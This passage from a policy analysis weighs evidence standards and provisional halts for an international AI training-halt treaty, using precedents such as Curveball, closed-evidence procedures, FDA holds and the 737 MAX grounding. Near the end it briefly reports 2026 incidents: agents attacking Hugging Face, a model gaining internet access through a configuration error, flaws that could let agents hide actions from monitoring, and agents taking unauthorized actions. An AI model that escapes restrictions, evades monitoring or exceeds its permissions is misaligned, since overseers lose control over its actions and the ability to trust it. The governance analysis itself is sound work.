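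The other governments could not test these claims, and the United States had barely tested them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an inquiry that President George W. Bush appointed, explains that the foreign intelligence service handling the engineer, code-named Curveball, would not let American agencies question him. The Pentagon's intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful, because it thought that was the analysts' job. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, the German service that handled him refused to vouch for his information or release the interview transcripts.

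The supporting sources were also weak. American officials had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, and another withdrew his account after the war. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by the time of the speech, but nobody told Powell.

Inspectors soon cast doubt on the claims they could examine. The United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March it announced that the documents were not authentic (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). Four days later the CIA memorandum *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted this conclusion.

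Nobody could refute the claim about mobile factories so quickly. Powell said they were carried on perhaps 18 trucks and asked how inspectors could find even one among the thousands on Iraq's roads. Because the trucks would be so hard to find, a failed search would also prove little. Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained that his side had seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation, but more time would hardly have let him prove that the trucks did not exist.

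Powell also treated missing records as evidence. He said the Security Council had placed the burden on Iraq to disarm, and that Iraq had never accounted for biological and chemical weapons it once had. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, agreed that Iraq had to provide the evidence. But he said of some 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

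Iraq may have been unable to prove some of its claims. It said it had destroyed the material on its own in 1991, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure what workers had poured into the ground years earlier. In February Iraq gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemicals, and the inspectors could at least interview them.

According to the WMD Commission, American analysts "shifted the burden of proof" and began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear programme. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996.

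The United States and its allies invaded in March without a new Security Council resolution authorising force. Investigators found no mobile weapons factories, and concluded that two trailers the invading forces captured were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. In June Blix repeated that it was unjustified to infer that an item existed just because it was unaccounted for, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

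If a data centre's records left some chip-hours unexplained, the gap could breach a duty to keep records and justify an inspection. Bad bookkeeping might account for some of the missing hours, so the gap would not show that the chips had trained a dangerous model, though an AI council would be tempted to treat it as proof.

### Procedures for closed evidence

Courts have several ways of using evidence that one party may not see. In Britain, a special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone the government wants to deport. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, and may therefore be unable to ask them about an alibi. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that the government must tell detainees in such cases enough about the allegations for them to instruct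 their advocates effectively.

The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let prosecutors keep confidential information secret if they used it only to find new evidence. They had to disclose it to the accused before relying on it at trial. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a similar rule, which nearly ended its first trial. Prosecutors had promised to keep secret more than 200 documents that might have helped Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, defend himself. The judges suspended the case in June 2008 because prosecutors could not show the documents even to them. It resumed after the organisations that had supplied the documents, chiefly the UN, agreed to release them.

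The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, limits the evidence that a state can use to request an inspection. The state may use data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information that it collected itself, or both. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules, explains that states must follow international law when they collect their own information, including by respecting other states' sovereignty. An inspection needs 30 votes on a 51-member council, which can penalise a state for an abusive request. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, must ask only for the information it needs.

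Curveball's account could not have supported a test-ban inspection by itself, because a defector's story is not technical information. An AI treaty should be less strict, because no instrument can detect an AI model's abilities the way seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion. Employees may be outsiders' only source on a secret model. A council could accept their reports as grounds for an inspection if the request named a site, a training run or a record that inspectors could check.

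The table compares how well these procedures would work between states that do not share security clearances.

| Procedure | What the accused state learns | Prospects between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with security clearances | Often only the conclusion | Poor, since neither government would clear the other's experts |
| Closed council session | Whatever the accuser is willing to show | Fair, if the accuser can spare some of its evidence, as in 1993 |
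| Written summary | The allegation without its source | Good, but someone both sides trust should compare it with the original |
| Special advocate | A summary, while the advocate sees everything | Poor for spies' reports, better for commercial secrets if the lawyer comes from a neutral country |
| Secret information used only as a lead | The new evidence that inspectors find | Best, because nobody has to trust the source |

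Using intelligence as a lead also lets inspectors check its quality. One tip led Blix's team to a private house containing documents on uranium enrichment. Others led to sites with no banned items, which helped show that weapons being moved around Iraq could be ordinary munitions.

China and the United States could begin by sharing less sensitive material. Paul Triolo told VOA that their planned channel for AI incidents could be useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how they protected sensitive information.

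### Redacted reports and dangerous biology

Developers' safety reports can contain commercial and hazardous information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

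A treaty could require an independent reviewer to read the full report and tell the council whether the redacted parts would change its conclusion. Otherwise the council could not tell whether a redacted paragraph contained instructions for a weapon or a test that went badly for the developer.

People who test AI models on biology can often publish a score without the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Its makers withhold the questions from the public, but reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A council would want a second group of biologists to read the questions, because outsiders can't tell from the score whether the questions test anything useful to an attacker.

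This kind of limited sharing needs preparation. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two research teams leave key details out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets, and that scientists and health officials who needed the details receive them privately. Nobody had set up a workable way to do this by March 2012, when the board approved revised versions for full publication. A treaty body should appoint its biologists and agree how they will handle results before a model produces any that need to be kept secret.

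Rivals may also suspect each other's biologists of collecting knowledge for weapons. Righetti's proposed trial with a relatively harmless virus would avoid much of this problem, since both governments could see everything. They could still argue about whether success with that virus meant the model could help with a dangerous one.

### A joint test on secret inputs

Suppose China has an unreleased model and the United States has biology questions that it won't show to China. A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip described in the previous section, could in principle run the test without revealing either:

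1. Engineers from both countries approve the program that will run the test, including the harness, the token budget and the marking.
2. The chip produces a signed statement that it is running exactly this program.
3. China supplies the encrypted model and the United States the encrypted questions, which only the protected part of the chip can unlock.
4. The chip reports whether the model passed, then erases everything else.

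China would still have to show that it had supplied the right model. The two sides would also have to limit the number of tests, because a tester who chooses the questions and sees each result could gradually learn a lot about the model.

Secrecy also makes the test worse. The Americans could not read the model's answers to see whether it had cheated or the harness had failed, and they would struggle to improve their prompts. A program can mark multiple-choice questions reliably, but a week-long research project needs human judgement. A sealed test would therefore suit some biology questions much better than the research clause.

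The technology works on current commercial chips, but not reliably enough for rival states to depend on. In October 2025 researchers showed that, with equipment costing less than $1,000, they could extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors and then forge the assurances that Nvidia's AI chips rely on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host government would have. The jointly trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart discuss could also host these tests, but the two governments would first have to agree on who would build and guard it.

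Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting the chip. In secure multiparty computation, each side splits its data into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and several computers compute on the pieces. This process is extremely slow for language models. PUMA, a 2023 method, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. At that speed, the 30 million tokens needed to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take about 285 years. A thousand questions with one-token answers would take at least three and a half days.

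The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea for nuclear inspections from 1996 to 2002. They developed instruments that would measure secret weapon components behind a barrier and show only a red or green light. The host country had to be sure that the instruments revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged the light. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into use.

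### What unchallengeable evidence can support

A treaty could permit an inquiry based on evidence that the accused state cannot challenge, but forbid a full halt based on that evidence alone. Comparing the harms of halting and not halting gives a reason to reject this rule, since a given probability of danger justifies the same response whether or not the evidence is secret.

Suppose an honest informant would report a dangerous model 60% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it did not. With a 5% prior, the report raises the probability that the model exists to 39%. If there is a 20% chance that the informant is a fabricator who would tell the same story either way, the probability is 13%, and if that chance is 50%, it is 7.4%. A council with a 5% threshold should apparently halt training in all three cases. If the informant was right, waiting for an inspection could delay the halt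 by months.

But fabrication would become more likely once secret reports could stop a rival's training, because governments would have a reason to invent them or to check them less carefully. If 90% of such reports came from fabricators, a report would raise the probability only from 5% to 5.3%, and the council could not tell that fabrication had become more common. Reports can also be wrong without the accuser lying. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the American assessments of Iraq, which were wrong anyway.

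An inspection is also far less disruptive than a halt, so a weak report can justify an inspection. In North Korea's case, the pictures supported a request for access, as the rule would allow. In Iraq's case, Powell's sources would have justified only a search for the trucks. The rule could not have prevented the war, because the United States acted without the Security Council's authorisation. It also would not have addressed the argument from missing weapons, which Iraq already knew about.

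Drafters would need to define "challenge". A state can answer an allegation without knowing who made it if the allegation is specific. If the council tells a government that a named data centre trained a dangerous model in March, the government can produce the centre's logs, but it can't do much to rebut a claim that it has such a model somewhere.

"Alone" is harder to define. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and open evidence raises the probability from 5% to 7.3%. A secret report from the informant with a 20% chance of being a fabricator then raises it to 18%. There would be no halt without the secret report, even though it is not the only evidence.

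The European Court of Human Rights has faced the same question about witnesses whom defendants could not cross-examine. It used to treat a conviction as unfair if such testimony was the "sole or decisive" evidence. In 2011 it relaxed this rule in a judgment on two British cases, allowing decisive testimony if the safeguards were strong enough. It upheld the conviction of a doctor whose accuser had died before the trial, partly because another patient had described a similar assault. It found the other trial unfair because the conviction depended on an absent witness and the defendant had no effective way to challenge his statement.

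A council could follow this approach and count the secret report in the 18% example if the accused state knew the specific allegation and had a chance to answer it. The open evidence would also have to come from a separate source and point to the same model. Requiring the open evidence alone to reach 10% would protect better against fabrication, but then the secret report could never change the decision. If the danger might arrive before inspectors could, the council might still order a short halt based on the secret report while inspectors checked it.

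## Provisional halts while evidence is checked

A two-stage design could work for any kind of evidence, including a secret report that inspectors need to check. Evidence that meets a low standard, such as a 5% probability, starts a provisional halt of fixed length, perhaps 30 days. Testers use that time to repeat the tests, read the logs and question the developer's engineers. The council then extends the halt only if the evidence meets a higher standard, such as "more likely than not".

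A short halt sacrifices less benefit than a long one, but that alone does not justify starting it on weaker evidence. Suppose each month of halted training sacrifices 1 unit of benefit, a full halt lasts a year, and a dangerous model would do 120 units of harm if nobody stopped it. Under the rule for weighing false alarms against missed triggers, a full halt that prevented all the harm would be worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 12/120, or 10%. A one-month halt sacrifices 1 unit, but it prevents only the harm that would become unavoidable if training continued during the check. If that is 20% of the total, or 24 units, the short halt is worthwhile above about 4%. If it is 5%, or 6 units, the threshold is about 17%, and the council would usually do better to run the check while training continued.

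The case for a low standard of evidence for a provisional halt depends on how much could go wrong during the check. A model that is already speeding up AI research could do a lot of damage in a month. If the concern is a training run that starts in three months, a one-month check can finish before the run begins.

### Conditions for acting early

The ICJ can also order provisional measures to protect a state's rights until the final judgment. The court must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights in dispute must be at least plausible, and the measures must protect those rights. There must be an urgent risk of irreparable harm, meaning that the harm could occur before the court decides the case.

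The Gambia obtained such an order about ten weeks after suing Myanmar for genocide. The judges told Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya and to preserve evidence, without first deciding whether Myanmar had genocidal intent.

"Plausible" is a low standard, but some requests fail it. In 2017 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused Ukraine's request for provisional measures against Russia under a treaty on financing terrorism, because Ukraine had not offered enough evidence that the people supplying money and weapons intended or knew that others would use them for terrorism. A halt treaty could borrow the ICJ's conditions by requiring plausible evidence that a model meets the clause, harm that nobody could undo, and a real chance that the harm would begin before the check ended. The ICJ's provisional orders are binding, but states do not always obey them. Russia ignored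 a March 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.

Article 5.7 of the WTO's rules on health measures lets a government adopt a provisional measure on insufficient evidence, provided it bases the measure on the available information. The government must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case in 1999 over its rule that exporters test each variety of certain fruits separately, partly because it had done neither.

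In a later dispute about apples, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, not just because scientists remain unsure after plenty of research. A halt council could use the same distinction. If three thorough tests have given conflicting results, the council is no longer waiting for evidence and should decide whether to order a full halt.

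### Drug trials and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. It can do this if, for example, the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The FDA can therefore stop a trial without finding that the drug is dangerous. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every problem, the FDA has 30 days to answer, and the trial cannot restart until the FDA agrees.

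A clinical hold continues by default, which gives the company a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. The FDA can use this rule more easily than a halt council could, because a hold usually stops one company's work on one drug, under a law the company accepted when it applied to run the trial.

Aviation regulators grounded the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet in March 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board, less than five months after a Lion Air plane of the same type crashed in Indonesia. China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March, noting that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had found no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the model a day later, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights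 had behaved alike.

Neither regulator knew the cause for certain when it acted. China considered the suspicious resemblance between the two crashes sufficient, while the FAA waited for data that supported a link. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts had already estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it, but the FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software.

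The two countries differed far more about when to end the grounding. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Some observers suspected that China's trade dispute with the United States had lengthened the delay. Rival governments would have the same suspicions about an AI halt, so a treaty needs to set the conditions for ending a halt as carefully as those for starting one.

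### Twenty models in a year

Suppose a treaty body tests 20 frontier models a year, and one of them is above the trigger threshold. The first-stage test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The second-stage check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

The first stage flags 20% of the 19 harmless models, causing an average of 3.8 false provisional halts a year. At 30 days each, these halts would stop training for 114 days a year if none overlapped. The check then wrongly confirms 5% of them, leaving about one false full halt every five years (0.19 a year). Without this second stage, there would be 3.8 false full halts a year.

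The extra check also makes a missed trigger more likely. The first stage alone misses the dangerous model 5% of the time. If a halt lapses whenever the check fails to confirm it, the model must test positive twice to stay halted. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the chance of missing the model rises to 14.5%.

The probabilities change as follows:

| Evidence so far | Chance that the model is over the trigger |
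|---|---|
| Before testing | 5% |
| Positive first test | 20% |
| Positive first test, positive check | 82% |
| Positive first test, negative check | 2.6% |

After a negative check, a council with a 5% threshold would lift the halt, while one with a 2% threshold would keep it and have no use for a higher second standard.

Provisional halts account for most of the days lost to false alarms. If a full halt lasted another 180 days, false full halts would add about 34 days a year to the 114 lost to provisional halts. Cutting the provisional halt to 15 days would save 57 days a year, more than eliminating false full halts would, provided that the testers could do the same work in half the time.

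The training time lost also depends on how many developers the halt covers. If five developers each produced four of the models, and a provisional halt covered only the developer whose model tested positive, each would lose about 23 days a year instead of 114. But other developers might have models with the same capability, and they could keep training them.

### When the check is inconclusive

A check may be inconclusive because logs are incomplete, the model cheated, or the testers ran out of time. Suppose now that 30% of checks, rather than none, are inconclusive, whether or not the model is dangerous.

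| Rule after an inconclusive check | Chance of missing the dangerous model | False extended halts a year |
|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses | 40% | 0.13 |
| The halt continues | 12% | 1.27 |

Whether a provisional halt lapses or continues by default when the check is unfinished has a larger effect than most improvements to the tests would. The default also gives parties a reason to delay the check. If halts lapse, a developer gains by answering slowly, and if they continue, a rival state gains by having its experts raise more questions.

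A fair rule would depend on who caused the delay. If the developer withheld records, the halt should continue until it produced them. If the testers were at fault, they could have one short extension, after which the developer could resume training but not start a larger run. An inconclusive check leaves the probability at 20%, which is too high to treat as a clean result.

### What the companies did in 2026

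OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work several times in 2026. The pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them.

| Pause | What started it | What stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber ability | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Stricter rules for training environments and more monitoring |
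| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents involving its agents | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | Security changes, with training resuming on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The start of the next model's pretraining, for at least six weeks | Anthropic will review its progress in January |

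After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code, according to its August statement. It then resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls before restarting the larger ones. This resembles a provisional halt that is lifted in stages as checks succeed.

The September pause began after a model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a pilot review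 earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's summer pauses followed three incidents that it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its November delay was instead meant to protect the next model's parameters better and improve its alignment, as Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

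These pauses show that a developer can stop large training runs for weeks and start them again. They are weaker evidence for the second stage of a treaty, because no outsider had to agree that the problem was solved. The companies also ended the pauses because they had strengthened their safeguards, not because anyone had found that the models lacked a dangerous capability. Under a clause that mentions only capability, stronger safeguards would not be a reason to lift a halt.

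Competition makes voluntary pauses fragile. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

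### Pausing together

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies partly blamed their reinforcement-learning environments for the summer incidents, so a discovery at one could have been a useful warning to the other.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to act on each other's discoveries. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training it, delays work on similar models, and stops releasing them. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research from publication. Other developers learn of the result and do the same. The first developer contains the model and investigates why it failed. Paused work resumes only when specified safety thresholds have been reached, so the pause continues by default.

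Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, ranging from a voluntary scheme that relies on public pressure to a legal duty to pause. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. The auditor could warn the other developers of a failure, which might ease the worry that competitors break competition law by agreeing to pause.

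The proposal leaves the standard of evidence open. It calls for a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but it is also meant to avoid missing dangerous models. A two-stage design eases this conflict by setting a low standard for a short pause and a high one for a longer pause. The proposal also doesn't define which models count as "similar". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic might have had to stop some of its training under a broad definition, while only OpenAI would have had to stop under a narrow one.

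### Waiting without a finding of danger

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes American legislation to slow it. The legislation would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

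This rule doesn't require a finding that the model is dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide whether its capabilities are "significantly greater", but that is easier to judge from ordinary benchmarks than whether a model could do AI research without human help. Developers would also know about the wait in advance. Training could continue with help from older models, so the wait would be much less disruptive than a halt but would prevent less.

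The wait could serve as the first stage of a halt procedure. If testers gave all 20 models in the example the second-stage check during the wait, the chance of missing the dangerous one would fall from 14.5% to 10%, because an error in the first test could no longer clear it. But false full halts would rise from 0.19 to 0.95 a year, and testers would have to make 20 thorough checks instead of about five.

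Amodei's other proposals do require findings. Mynavi News describes mandatory testing by a government agency or an approved outsider. The authorities could then block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models whose safety and security fell short of the standard for their level of capability. This would give the authorities nearly the power over American developers that a halt council would need, and Amodei would have to answer the same questions about who must prove what and how strong the proof must be.

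Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. If a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable until the 14 days are over. Safety and security research is exempt.

### Too weak, or too easy to abuse

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a computer model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

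Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a larger figure for the 14-day wait but still scorns it. He assumes six more generations of models before people lose control, and no progress during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, a 60-day wait would give 360 days, almost three times Gould and Bostock's estimate. The difference shows how much the benefit depends on what developers can do with older models. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its competitors do.

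A longer wait is the obvious fix. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would be harder to enforce than a halt to a training run, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

Other critics question the power to block models. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection also applies to the second stage of a halt, because a negative check would look like official clearance. The council could reduce the problem by reporting the remaining probability, such as the 2.6% in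 the example, instead of declaring the model safe.

In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that officials would hold a kill switch with nobody to check them, and that large developers would write the rules to suit themselves. The AI Futures Project, which wants much stricter limits than he does, shares some of his concern about officials. It warns that a malicious government could misuse individual risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing would apply to all frontier companies equally.

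A low first standard makes such abuse easier. In the example, a harmless model has a one-in-five chance of a positive first test, so an official who chose which models to test and how often could halt a disfavoured developer's training several times a year. The treaty should therefore fix the testing schedule and require new evidence before anyone can halt the same model again.

### Halts that last too long or end too soon

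Several of the precedents support the objection that temporary measures become permanent. Myanmar was still under the ICJ's provisional order almost seven years after the court issued it. In 2003 the European Union relabelled its ban on five of the disputed beef hormones as provisional while it sought more evidence, and the ban was still in force two decades later.

Repeated short halts can also add up to an almost permanent one. If the first-stage test wrongly flagged half of all harmless models, it would cause 9.5 false provisional halts a year, or 285 days without frontier training. Developers would have less than three months a year to train frontier models, even if every halt ended on time. A treaty could cap the number of days each year that training can be provisionally halted, but a dangerous model might appear after the council had used them up. Suspending a test that produces too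 many false alarms would be safer, if a replacement was ready.

An expiry date protects developers better than a promise to review the halt. The council should have to meet the higher standard to extend the halt past that date, and again at each later renewal. Article 5.7's duty to look for missing evidence would also help, because a government that had stopped investigating could not keep citing uncertainty to justify the halt.

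But if a halt expires early, training of a dangerous model can resume. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack appeared 46 days after the attack on the company's servers began, so a 30-day halt would have ended before the council could read it. Righetti's proposed laboratory trial might take three months. If every provisional halt in the example lasted 90 days, false positives alone would halt training for 342 days of the year, so the council cannot stop all frontier training for that long after every positive result. It could reserve 90-day halts for the suspect model and its successors, or for cases in which a second quick test is also positive.

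Governments may also end a halt before the evidence has been checked because companies or allies object. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. They cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. The restriction applied to access, not training, but a training halt that officials could negotiate away in private would have the same weaknesses.

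A treaty could require the council to publish its reasons for lifting a halt and the test results behind them, with hazardous details removed. It could also ease the pressure to lift a halt by reducing the income companies lose during one. The AI Futures Project suggests that during a temporary pause companies could use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They would keep earning money, but auditors would have to check that the chips were not being used for anything else. Developers might still generate training data before the pause, which would let them recover some of the lost progress quickly when it ended.
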